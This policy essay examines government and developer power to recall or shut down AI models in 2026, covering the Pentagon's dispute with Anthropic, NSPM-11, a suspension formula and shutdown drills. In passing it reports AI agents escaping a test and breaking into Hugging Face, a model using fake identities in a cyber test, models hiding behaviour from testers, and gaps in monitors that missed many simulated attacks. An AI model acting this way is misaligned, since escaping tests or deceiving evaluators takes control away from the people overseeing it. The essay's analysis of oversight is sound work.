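Allies got Fable 5 back on 1 July with everyone else, but waited longer for Mythos 5 because the approved list of 26 June left out foreign governments. American export rules already treat close allies more leniently for many sensitive goods, so the Commerce Department could have exempted those allies' security agencies from the start.

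### Britain's testers

Britain's difficulties continued after the order ended. The AI Security Institute depends on developers to provide the models it tests. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released that model in September without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The institute had earlier found Mythos 5 using fake identities in a cyber test. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), Anthropic did not explain the omission or link it to that finding. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that the institute would not get OpenAI's new models either.

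*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites Telegraph reporting that the White House had decided to block British officials from testing advanced American models, then reversed that decision in October. The decision to block testing would explain why two rival companies held back their models in the same month. By 1 December the institute had published results for two of OpenAI's latest models. Meanwhile, the British government was preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation.

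In this episode, Britain lost the ability to test a model, even though nobody switched one off. A government that can't test a model has to rely on the developer or the US government to tell it how dangerous the model is, so it can't easily judge whether a recall is justified.

### Models of their own

Several allies were already paying for alternatives before the June order. In 2024 Canada committed up to C$2 billion to computing capacity. In 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, and Britain set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral. The June order gave supporters of these plans a stronger argument.

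The US armed forces run GPS, and until 2000 they deliberately made its civilian signal less accurate. Europe spent more than €10 billion on its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly so that Washington could not deny it the service. Galileo opened in 2016 and does roughly the same job as GPS. Independence in AI would be harder to keep, because a European model would have to keep catching up with American ones that improve every few months.

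Most of the new data centres will probably use American-designed chips. This is still dependence, but a less risky kind, because the US government can refuse to sell more chips but can't ordinarily switch off those already installed.

An open-weight model is a cheaper reserve. The strongest ones are Chinese, and many security agencies would hesitate to let one search their own country's power grid. But they could run it on machines with no outside connection. An agency that preferred an American model could still keep a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro for emergencies, and no government could recall that copy.

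### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The most detailed public account of the dispute between Anthropic and American defence and intelligence agencies is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers got. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

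In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them, arguing among other things that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the court's order, found the two threats hard to reconcile, since using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

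Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it that day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 5 March, the Pentagon told its offices in a memorandum to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Hegseth said that Anthropic would keep supplying them for up to six months to allow "a seamless transition", but allied governments got no transition period in June.

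### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote on 2 March that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude in the middle of a military operation. Two weeks later he told the court that the company was "reasonably likely" to alter the model or shut it off.

Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it only supplies the model. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it, or see what anyone asks it. In his next statement, on 24 March, Michael no longer claimed otherwise. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

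They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Testing might well miss a carefully hidden change, but the same is true of any developer's model. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" models.

The Pentagon had a better complaint about the two banned uses. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. No commander should have to phone a supplier during an operation. But the Pentagon could avoid this by buying from another company, as Lin agreed it was free to do, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

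### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives the history of the Washington case.

| | San Francisco district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on sabotage of military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
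| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the designation and the wider bans | 8 April: leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| What followed | Permanent injunction against the bans | 13 October: Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Lin held that the statute before her was aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly refusing a contract term. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it.

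The majority in Washington thought the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas also wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Such a shutdown wouldn't require remote access, because a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests before handing it over. Refusals can also be accidental. One in combat would be much more serious than those in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

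Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but it doesn't explain why a contractor with no military work should have to drop Claude. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic says the Washington ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

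The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take it. Until a court decides otherwise, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work.

### What NSPM-11 requires

The White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, a week before the order against Fable 5. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that their people depend on for missions. The same clause covers material changes to the system made without the government's "knowledge and approval".

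It is unclear whether approval would also permit a shutdown. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) suggests that it would, so a developer that found a dangerous fault could at least ask permission to switch the model off. On a stricter reading, the developer should have no means of switching it off.

The memorandum instructs agencies, not companies, so a developer is bound by the clause only if it signs a contract containing it. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* describes the clause as stopping a company from withdrawing a model on its own, even over safety concerns, and that may be its effect.

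Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calls contract termination the "backstop" in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The threat of termination may deter a supplier, but it is little use once a model has become unavailable, because ending the contract doesn't bring the model back. Having models from several suppliers, as the memorandum instructs, would help more at that point.

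A contract can forbid a developer to shut off a model, but whoever hosts the model is still able to. An agency that takes the word "capability" literally therefore has to run the model on machines that the government controls.

### When the government has its own copy

If Anthropic found a serious fault in Claude Gov, it could warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement, but the Pentagon would decide when to stop using the faulty model. Anthropic can't patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software, so it would have to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would test before anyone used it.

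Anthropic would probably also take longer to notice the fault. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but the company can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene.

A government that holds its own copy of the model's weights is protected against a sudden cut-off, but it still relies on the developer for the next version. It also has to pay for hardware and guard the weights, and every extra copy gives spies another target.

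An allied government would need Washington's cooperation to get such a copy, because sending weights abroad is the clearest case of exporting a model. Once the copy had arrived, another order like June's could stop updates to it but not switch it off.

### Are Washington's two positions consistent?

In June the US government made Anthropic turn off a model for allies, which, as Just Security pointed out, is what NSPM-11 was meant to stop any company doing to the United States. The government can answer that a state is responsible for its own security first, so it owes its soldiers equipment that works but owes foreign governments only what it has promised them. It ran GPS this way, keeping the accurate signal for its own forces and chosen allies. NSPM-11 is also aimed at companies and adversaries, not at the government itself, and both policies let the government decide when a model is turned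 off.

This makes the two positions consistent, but an ally can apply the same principle. It would then not rely on a hosted American model for anything vital, and would either demand a copy to run on its own machines or use another country's model. If enough allies do this, the US government will lose much of its power to recall a model abroad, even when the danger is real.

The June order also seems to have cut off parts of the US government, since federal agencies were among those reconnected to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The Commerce Department made the decision, so NSPM-11 offers no protection against it.

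### What each exemption leaves running

Even if a state has every right to exempt its forces from a recall, the exemption leaves some copies of a dangerous model running. How much this matters depends on the danger. In June officials feared that foreign attackers would jailbreak Fable 5, and a copy on a closed American military network would not have helped them. But if a model has begun to hide its actions or pursue a goal nobody gave it, the military copies may be the most urgent to stop, because they could be connected to weapons or classified systems, and a blanket exemption would keep them running.

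Hospitals, power companies and banks can also argue that they need a model too much to lose it. If they all win exemptions, a recall will mainly affect people who use the model for tasks such as homework and spreadsheets. Officials may also order recalls more readily if their own agencies can keep using the model.

A better rule would stop a supplier from cutting off the armed forces on its own, but would ensure that someone in government could still switch the model off. NSPM-11 partly does this by requiring that agencies be able to monitor and correct their AI systems. Its public text doesn't require developers to report a dangerous fault, and it neither sets a deadline nor names an official who must act on the report, though a classified annex may do so. With those additions, a developer that found such a fault would know whom to tell, and the official would have to stop the model or take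 responsibility for leaving it on.

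## What a credible ability to shut down is worth

Every exemption from a recall makes a model harder to stop, and so does every customer who can't manage without it. How much that matters depends on how useful it is to be able to stop a model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams set out the basic case for having that ability in 2023. Researchers have since learnt that failures to stop a model have as much to do with the law and people's willingness to act as with engineering.

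### The case in four steps

Some dangers appear only after release. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that testers can't try every use of a general-purpose model, and that some faults show up only when the model interacts with other software or when people make determined efforts to abuse it. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over. People keep making a released model more capable, for example by connecting it to new tools, so it may later be able to do things that nobody could have tested before release. Amazon found its bypass of Fable 5 only after the launch, despite extensive outside testing.

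Fixes take time because the developer has to find the cause, change the model or its filters, and check that the change works and hasn't broken anything else. For Fable 5 this took more than two weeks.

Stopping the model limits the harm in the meantime, but only if it happens soon enough. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. Anthropic needed more than four hours to switch off Fable 5, too slow to stop a failure of that kind. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets a formal requirement that whoever oversees an AI system must be able to detect a problem and intervene faster than the system can act.

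The last step in the argument is that a developer will take more care before release if it expects a dangerous model to be recalled, because it would lose revenue and customers. This argument from incentives is plausible but could be wrong in two ways. First, a developer might take less care because it thinks it can always pull the model later. O'Brien and colleagues worried that competition would push companies to rely too heavily on corrections after release. Second, the threat encourages care only if careful developers are less likely to face a recall than careless ones. If officials act on rumour or dislike, a developer gains more from lobbying than from testing.

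### Means, authority and willingness

The ability to shut down a model is credible if, and only if, somebody has the means to stop it, the authority to use those means, and the willingness to do so in time.

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) studied 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI. In 972 of them, nothing interrupted the system while it was doing harm. In 506 of those 972, nobody had the legal authority to stop the system or to make someone else stop it. In another 126, the technology to stop it didn't exist. In the remaining 340, somebody could have stopped it but didn't.

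These figures are a rough guide at best. Two language models classified the incidents, Perez settled some of their disagreements, and the database contains only reported harms. Most cases involved problems such as deepfakes and biased scoring, and Perez chose to count deepfakes spreading across platforms as a legal gap. The pattern was reversed for systems that act on their own. Of the 35 cases where a stop was possible in principle but absent, 30 lacked the technology, though most of those systems were vehicles or robots.

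#### Means

A hosted model is simple to shut down. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?* Shutdown is harder when the model runs an agent. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent, from the model to the electricity supply, and different companies usually control them. Instructions the agent has already sent may still take effect after the developer stops the model, and if the customer shuts down the agent's server, somebody can restart the agent elsewhere.

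*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that US officials couldn't count on stopping a rogue AI by cutting its electricity. In two recent events, data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power. Officials would also have to find the right building, and neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut its power quickly. The paper therefore puts this measure last in a sequence of six, after steps such as revoking the agent's passwords and asking the data centre's operator to shut down.

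The means of shutting down a model should also include something to take over its work. Without that, nobody can safely use the switch, even if it works. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of driving, where another system has to take control when the main one stops.

#### Authority

Governments mostly lack clear authority to shut down a model, which is why the Commerce Department used export law in June. A company's employees can lack that authority too. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning. By five, the security team has realized that something is badly wrong, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team's leader shuts the model down anyway, because the company's written plan allows it. Without that permission, most employees would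 hesitate to switch off their employer's main product.

Contracts can also hinder a shutdown. A developer that has guaranteed its service will be available 99.9% of the time may face claims if it shuts the service down for safety, unless the contract makes an exception. Under NSPM-11, US defence agencies must try to ensure that no supplier can switch off an AI system their missions depend on.

#### Willingness

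People often don't stop something even when they have the authority to. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to climb away and try again. A developer's managers have less at stake personally than pilots, who could die in a crash, and they know that a shutdown will send customers to competitors. Vermeer thinks the incentives "are just not aligned" with using a kill switch, even where building one is easy.

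OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days after users protested. That was a product decision, not a safety emergency, but a developer recalling a popular model for safety could expect similar pressure. Written commitments might help managers resist it. But Perez found that the current safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not provide for halting a model that is already running.

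O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI developers form a club to share large losses, as shipowners do. A company that had to withdraw a dangerous model would then recover part of its losses from its rivals, which would make managers more willing to withdraw it. But companies would also lose less money by being careless, so the club should pay less to a company that skipped obvious tests.

### A rule for deciding

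When an alarm comes in, nobody knows for certain whether it is true. A simple rule is to suspend the model when

**p × e × H > C**

where

- *p* is the chance that the alarm is true;
- *H* is the harm to expect during the suspension period if the alarm is true and the model stays on;
- *e* is the share of that harm that a recall would prevent;
- *C* is what the model's dependents would lose.

The left side is the harm that a recall can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the loss it causes those who depend on the model, whether or not the alarm is correct.

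The figures that follow are invented. Suppose the harm (H) is $1 billion and the cost of a recall (C) is $50 million. If most attackers could switch to another model, a recall might prevent only a fifth of the harm (e = 0.2), and it would be worthwhile only if the alarm had more than a 25% chance of being true. If attackers have no good substitute and a recall would prevent four-fifths of the harm (e = 0.8), the threshold falls to 6.25%.

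| Situation, with H at $1 billion | e | C | Suspend if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers have good substitutes | 0.2 | $50 million | 25% |
| Attackers have few substitutes | 0.8 | $50 million | 6.25% |
| The same, after dependence has doubled | 0.8 | $100 million | 12.5% |
| The same as the second row, but fallbacks halve the loss | 0.8 | $25 million | 3.1% |
| A recall aimed at the riskiest users or functions | 0.6 | $10 million | 1.7% |

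Growing dependence raises C, so officials need stronger evidence before a recall makes sense. In the first row, a recall can prevent at most $200 million of harm. If dependents would lose more than that, switching the model off wouldn't be justified even if officials were certain the alarm was correct. More use can also raise H if the fault harms ordinary users, as flattery does. But if the danger comes from a few skilled attackers, another million office workers using the model raise C but not H.

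Fallbacks and targeted recalls lower C. A tested fallback therefore protects the company that pays for it and also makes a dangerous model easier to stop. This is a reason for governments to require fallbacks in hospitals and power grids, where companies might otherwise decide that a recall is too unlikely to prepare for.

An aimed recall has a lower threshold than a full one, but it isn't always the better choice. With the figures in the table and a 10% chance that the alarm is true, an aimed recall prevents $60 million of expected harm and costs $10 million, a net gain of $50 million. A full recall with e at 0.8 has a net gain of only $30 million. Above a 20% chance, the full recall has the larger net gain, because the extra expected harm it prevents exceeds the extra $40 million it costs. Officials could begin with an aimed recall and widen it if the alarm starts to look more likely to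 be true.

Timing also matters, because attackers may do much of their damage in the first days, before anyone has closed the gaps, while most businesses can catch up after a short interruption. Suppose $300 million of the $1 billion in harm would fall in the first two days, but only $2 million of the $50 million cost to dependents. Even with e at 0.2, a two-day suspension is worthwhile if p is above about 3.3%. To continue after that, officials would need p to be above roughly 34%, since less harm remains to prevent and nearly all the cost is still to come. Weak evidence can therefore justify a short suspension, as long as somebody has to decide again when it ends.

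In practice the numbers will be guesses, and each side will choose guesses that suit it. The rule is still useful because it shows what they disagree about. In June, officials thought the bypass unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5, which would make H very large. Anthropic replied that other models could do the same things, which would make e close to zero.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each alarm separately, but a recall also affects what developers do next. Suspending a model may be worth slightly more than the formula implies if the company ignored its own testers before releasing it, because the suspension warns other companies. But if the company took every reasonable precaution, developers learn from the suspension that being careful brings them no benefit.

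False alarms do lasting damage too. At a threshold of 6.25%, officials who acted on alarms that barely met it would be wrong fifteen times out of sixteen. The public would conclude that the officials didn't know what they were doing, even if the evidence justified each decision. O'Brien and colleagues warn of "alert fatigue", in which staff who have seen many false alarms stop treating new ones as emergencies. Customers may also look for ways round a recall if the last three proved unnecessary. It is better to reserve full shutdowns for stronger evidence than the formula requires, and to answer weaker alarms with filters, limits or a very short pause.

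Some harm, on the other hand, is irreversible. Dependents who lose two weeks of work can usually make up for it, but once the design of a dangerous pathogen has spread, nobody can take it back. When only one of the two possible mistakes is permanent, it makes sense to recall a model at a lower probability of harm than the formula gives. This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anybody can justify any recall by imagining a large enough disaster. Officials who rely on it should have to show evidence that the particular model could cause the disaster, such as a test in which it performed the dangerous step.

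### Objections to a government switch

A government could use a shutdown power against a company it dislikes or a chatbot that criticises it. A federal judge has already found that the Trump administration punished Anthropic for criticising it, though another court upheld part of what the administration did. Ryoji Morii points out in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* that a single office could abuse the power, but that the power is useless in an emergency if too many people have to agree.

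One answer is to let a single official order a shutdown that lapses after, say, 72 hours unless a judge has seen the evidence and extended it. Three days is still long enough to shut down a chatbot just before an election, so the law should also ban shutdowns over the political views in a model's output. Refusing to create the power doesn't remove the danger of abuse, because officials can instead use a law meant for something else, with fewer limits, as they did in June.

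A switch is also a target for attackers. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. Perez also describes an AI agent that shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. In *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), the lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen go further and say they expect a mandatory switch to cause the disaster it is supposed to prevent.

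The size of this risk depends on the design. Developers can already turn off their own models, so an attacker who takes over the right accounts can too. A law that requires a developer to answer a verified order adds little to that risk, but a button in a government office that works directly on every developer's servers would add a great deal. So would a scheme that Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described to Hall, in which every data-centre chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities each minute. Anyone who blocked those messages could take down hospitals and banks along with the rogue model. It is safer for the government to send its order to named people at the company, who check that it is genuine and then use the company's own controls. This takes some minutes, but the delay is worthwhile except against the fastest failures.

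After a recall, some users will move to models with weaker safeguards, which lowers e in the rule. The value of e could even be negative, for example if a recall drove many people from a slightly faulty model to one that will help with almost anything. The developer can reduce the problem by immediately offering a safer model of its own, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8. This will satisfy most programmers, but it won't stop most criminals from switching.

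If one developer shuts down its model, rivals, especially foreign ones, may keep running theirs. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US* (Hale, 2026) sums up this objection in its title and reports that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The objection is strong for a country that hosts few leading models, and for dangers that any leading model would pose. It is much weaker when one model has a fault of its own. If a hospital's model starts recommending the wrong doses, switching it off protects the patients whatever happens in other countries. Where several models may share a fault, the developer that finds it should tell its competitors so that they can check their own.

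### Would a recall have helped in the summer of 2026?

Public pressure for kill switches grew after AI agents broke into outside systems that summer. These incidents began in developers' own tests, so recalling public access would have done almost nothing to stop them. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Disconnecting every OpenAI customer that day would not have stopped the agents, because they weren't using customers' accounts. In the rule's terms, e would have been close to zero and C enormous.

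A recall might even have made things worse. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, with help from its AI agents. If those agents had been running on a model that OpenAI or the government had just recalled, Hugging Face would have lost part of its defence during the attack.

OpenAI controlled the computers but lacked a way to notice and stop its own test. According to Perez, the company traced the break-in to its own agents only four days after Hugging Face had stopped it. Axios reports that OpenAI's own estimate, made with hindsight, is that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic's monitoring also has large gaps. When the company ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitors ten times each, the monitors caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them.

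Stopping a test does little harm because no customer depends on it, so a developer should be willing to do it on very thin evidence. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and continued the rest in isolation.

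A break-in during a test can still be a reason to recall a public model if the same fault is likely to appear when customers use it. The developer would need to check whether the public version behaves the same way with its safeguards on. Authorities can't switch off an escaped copy until they know where it is, so *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes ways for them to find out which hardware a rogue system is running on.

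### Practising a shutdown

In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped someone else in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Perez tells the story to show that a working button isn't enough. Two accidents can't prove that the campaign made the difference, but it is plausible that people act faster when they have already thought about what to do.

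AI developers and officials have had little practice responding to AI incidents. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current responses as fragmented and sometimes improvised. It calls for exercises and for tested plans tailored to developers, the companies that use their models, and regulators. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes measuring how long each team takes to assess an alarm and how widely others adopt the fix.

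Talking through an invented incident around a table is a good start, because it will show whether anyone knows whom to call. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, list what officials need to know before giving an order: where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. A team that can't answer these questions during the exercise is unlikely to be able to when an incident happens.

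The developer should then stop a real model that customers don't need. It could put a test model on its own service and on a partner's cloud, have some agents run long tasks on it, and start the exercise at three on a Sunday morning with the chief executive unreachable. It should measure the time from the alarm to the last answer that any user receives, including those who reach the model through a cloud company. Some exercises should begin with a forged order, to see whether staff check it. The team should also practise restoring the model, since in July some routes to Fable 5 on Amazon's cloud still failed hours after its return.

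None of this tests whether those who depend on a model can manage without it. Developers could offer a discount to customers who switch off their preferred model for an hour, as a bank might do to test its exit plan. Regulators should want to know about any customers that can't operate without the model.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes a strict rule that if dependence on an AI system prevents a safe shutdown, the system may not take further actions that affect safety until its operators have made a safe shutdown possible again. Applying this rule suddenly in a busy hospital could itself harm patients. It would work better as a condition of installing the system, because the staff still remember at that point how to do the job without it.
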